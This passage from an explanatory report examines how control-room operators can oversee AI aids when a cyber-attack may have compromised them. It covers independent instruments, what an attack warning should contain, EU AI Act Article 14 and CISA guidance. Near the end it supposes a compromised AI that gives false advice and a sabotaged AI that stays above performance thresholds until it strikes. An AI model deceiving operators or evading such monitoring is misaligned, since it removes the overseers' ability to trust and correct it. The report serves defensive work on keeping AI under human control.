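People in the plant can provide a check that needs no wiring. CISA suggests training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage and their own senses. Baldissone and colleagues also give field staff a part in the response to a cyber-attack. The control room operator first recognises the attack and establishes how much of the control system it has compromised, then follows a procedure that keeps the plant running or stops it safely. If no suitable procedure exists, or the procedure fails, the operator works with field staff to make the plant safe.

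A field worker should report what a gauge shows before hearing what the control room expects, because the expected value can anchor the reading. They should also make the call on equipment that doesn't share the plant's network. However, field checks are slow, and some places are too dangerous for people to enter. These checks will be even harder at advanced reactors that operators run from a distant control centre.

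Engineers adding an AI to a plant can keep the existing gauges independent of it. CISA recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI, preferably in one direction only, without giving the AI lasting access to that network. A compromised AI could then give false advice but could not alter the gauges that would contradict it. CISA also says plants should ideally show AI monitoring results on existing control room screens. This is convenient, but an intruder in the screen software could then falsify both the gauge readings and the monitoring results.

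### What a warning of an attack should say

Gontar's vague warning didn't clearly help pilots under attack, and they said afterwards that they would have liked more detail.

Attacks also differ in what they do to readings. Baldissone and colleagues name three types and note that each requires its own response. A denial-of-service attack overloads a system, so readings may stop arriving. In a man-in-the-middle attack, an intruder intercepts readings on their way to the screen and can change them. A replay attack shows old readings as if they were new. An operator who is told only that there may be a cyber-attack doesn't know whether the screen will go blank or look normal.

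A more useful warning would tell the operator:

- which readings may be false, and since when
- which sources are still sound, and why
- what to do now, including whether to keep the process running
- who can confirm the warning, and when the next update will come.

For the tank, the warning might read: "The level and flow displays may have been false since 02:00. The pipeline company's meter is on a separate network. Stop the transfer and send someone to measure the level. Call the security desk to confirm. The next update is at 03:00." The reasons for including these details come from what the pilots asked for and how the attacks work, not from an experiment that compared this warning with a vague one.

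Security staff often won't know all of this at first, but saying so and naming one reliable gauge would still help operators more than a general alert. A false warning, however, could direct operators to a gauge that the intruder controls or frighten them into a shutdown. Operators should therefore confirm any warning by calling a phone number they already have, not one given in the message.

### Which designs depend on the suspect system

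| Design | Where its information comes from | Value if an intruder controls the suspect system |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | The suspect system | None from a high figure, since the intruder can set it |
| Graded alarms | The suspect system | Little, since the intruder can downgrade a real alarm |
| Handing tasks back | The plant's gauges and the operator's experience | Some, if the gauges are sound |
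| Judging first | The evidence the operator sees | Some, if that evidence bypasses the suspect system |
| Comparing readings with physical laws | Several related readings | Good unless the intruder falsifies them all consistently |
| Separate instruments and field checks | Outside the suspect system | Good until the intruder reaches them too |
| Warning of an attack | Whoever detected the attack | Good if the sender and the channel are outside the system |

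A company shouldn't choose only from the bottom of the table. Confidence displays and graded alarms help with accidental faults, which operators face far more often. But they cannot replace an independent source, and a plant that spends its whole budget on them is no better protected against an intruder. The physical check is probably the best value where suitable meters already exist, because it exposes stuck gauges, leaks and careless falsifications.

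### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online text of the relevant provision with the amendments of July 2026, requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

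- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on the system's output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it in a safe state.

Awareness is the weakest item on this list, since teaching the students in Skitka's study about automation errors had only a limited effect. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that by focusing on providers, the Act does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Article 14 does address design by calling for suitable interface tools, but a provider cannot control how many alarms an operator handles or how long the shift lasts.

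Article 14 also doesn't require an independent source of evidence, so an operator who has the right to override a compromised system may have no way of knowing when to do so. The article requires separate confirmation by at least two people only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, with exceptions for policing and border control.

The duty has not taken effect yet. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery.

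Many control room aids may fall outside the duty. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's commentary on the Commission's draft guidelines, calls this category narrow because a system must meet several conditions. An AI that summarises logs for an operator might not count as a safety component, even though a false summary could lead to an accident.

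Official guidance on AI in nuclear plants is at an earlier stage, as the gaps in the NRC's guides show.

CISA's voluntary guidance deals more directly with what operators need. The agency says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. It advises companies to keep people involved wherever an AI actively controls equipment, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also advises staff to ask for clear documentation of how an AI reached its output, but acknowledges that tools for explaining AI may not be adequate for these settings.

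Companies should also set a minimum level of performance for an AI and return to ordinary automation or manual control when it falls below that level. This works for an AI that gradually becomes less accurate, but an AI compromised by a patient saboteur would stay above the minimum until the attack. Operators therefore need the authority to switch the AI off on suspicion alone, and a plant that they can run without it.
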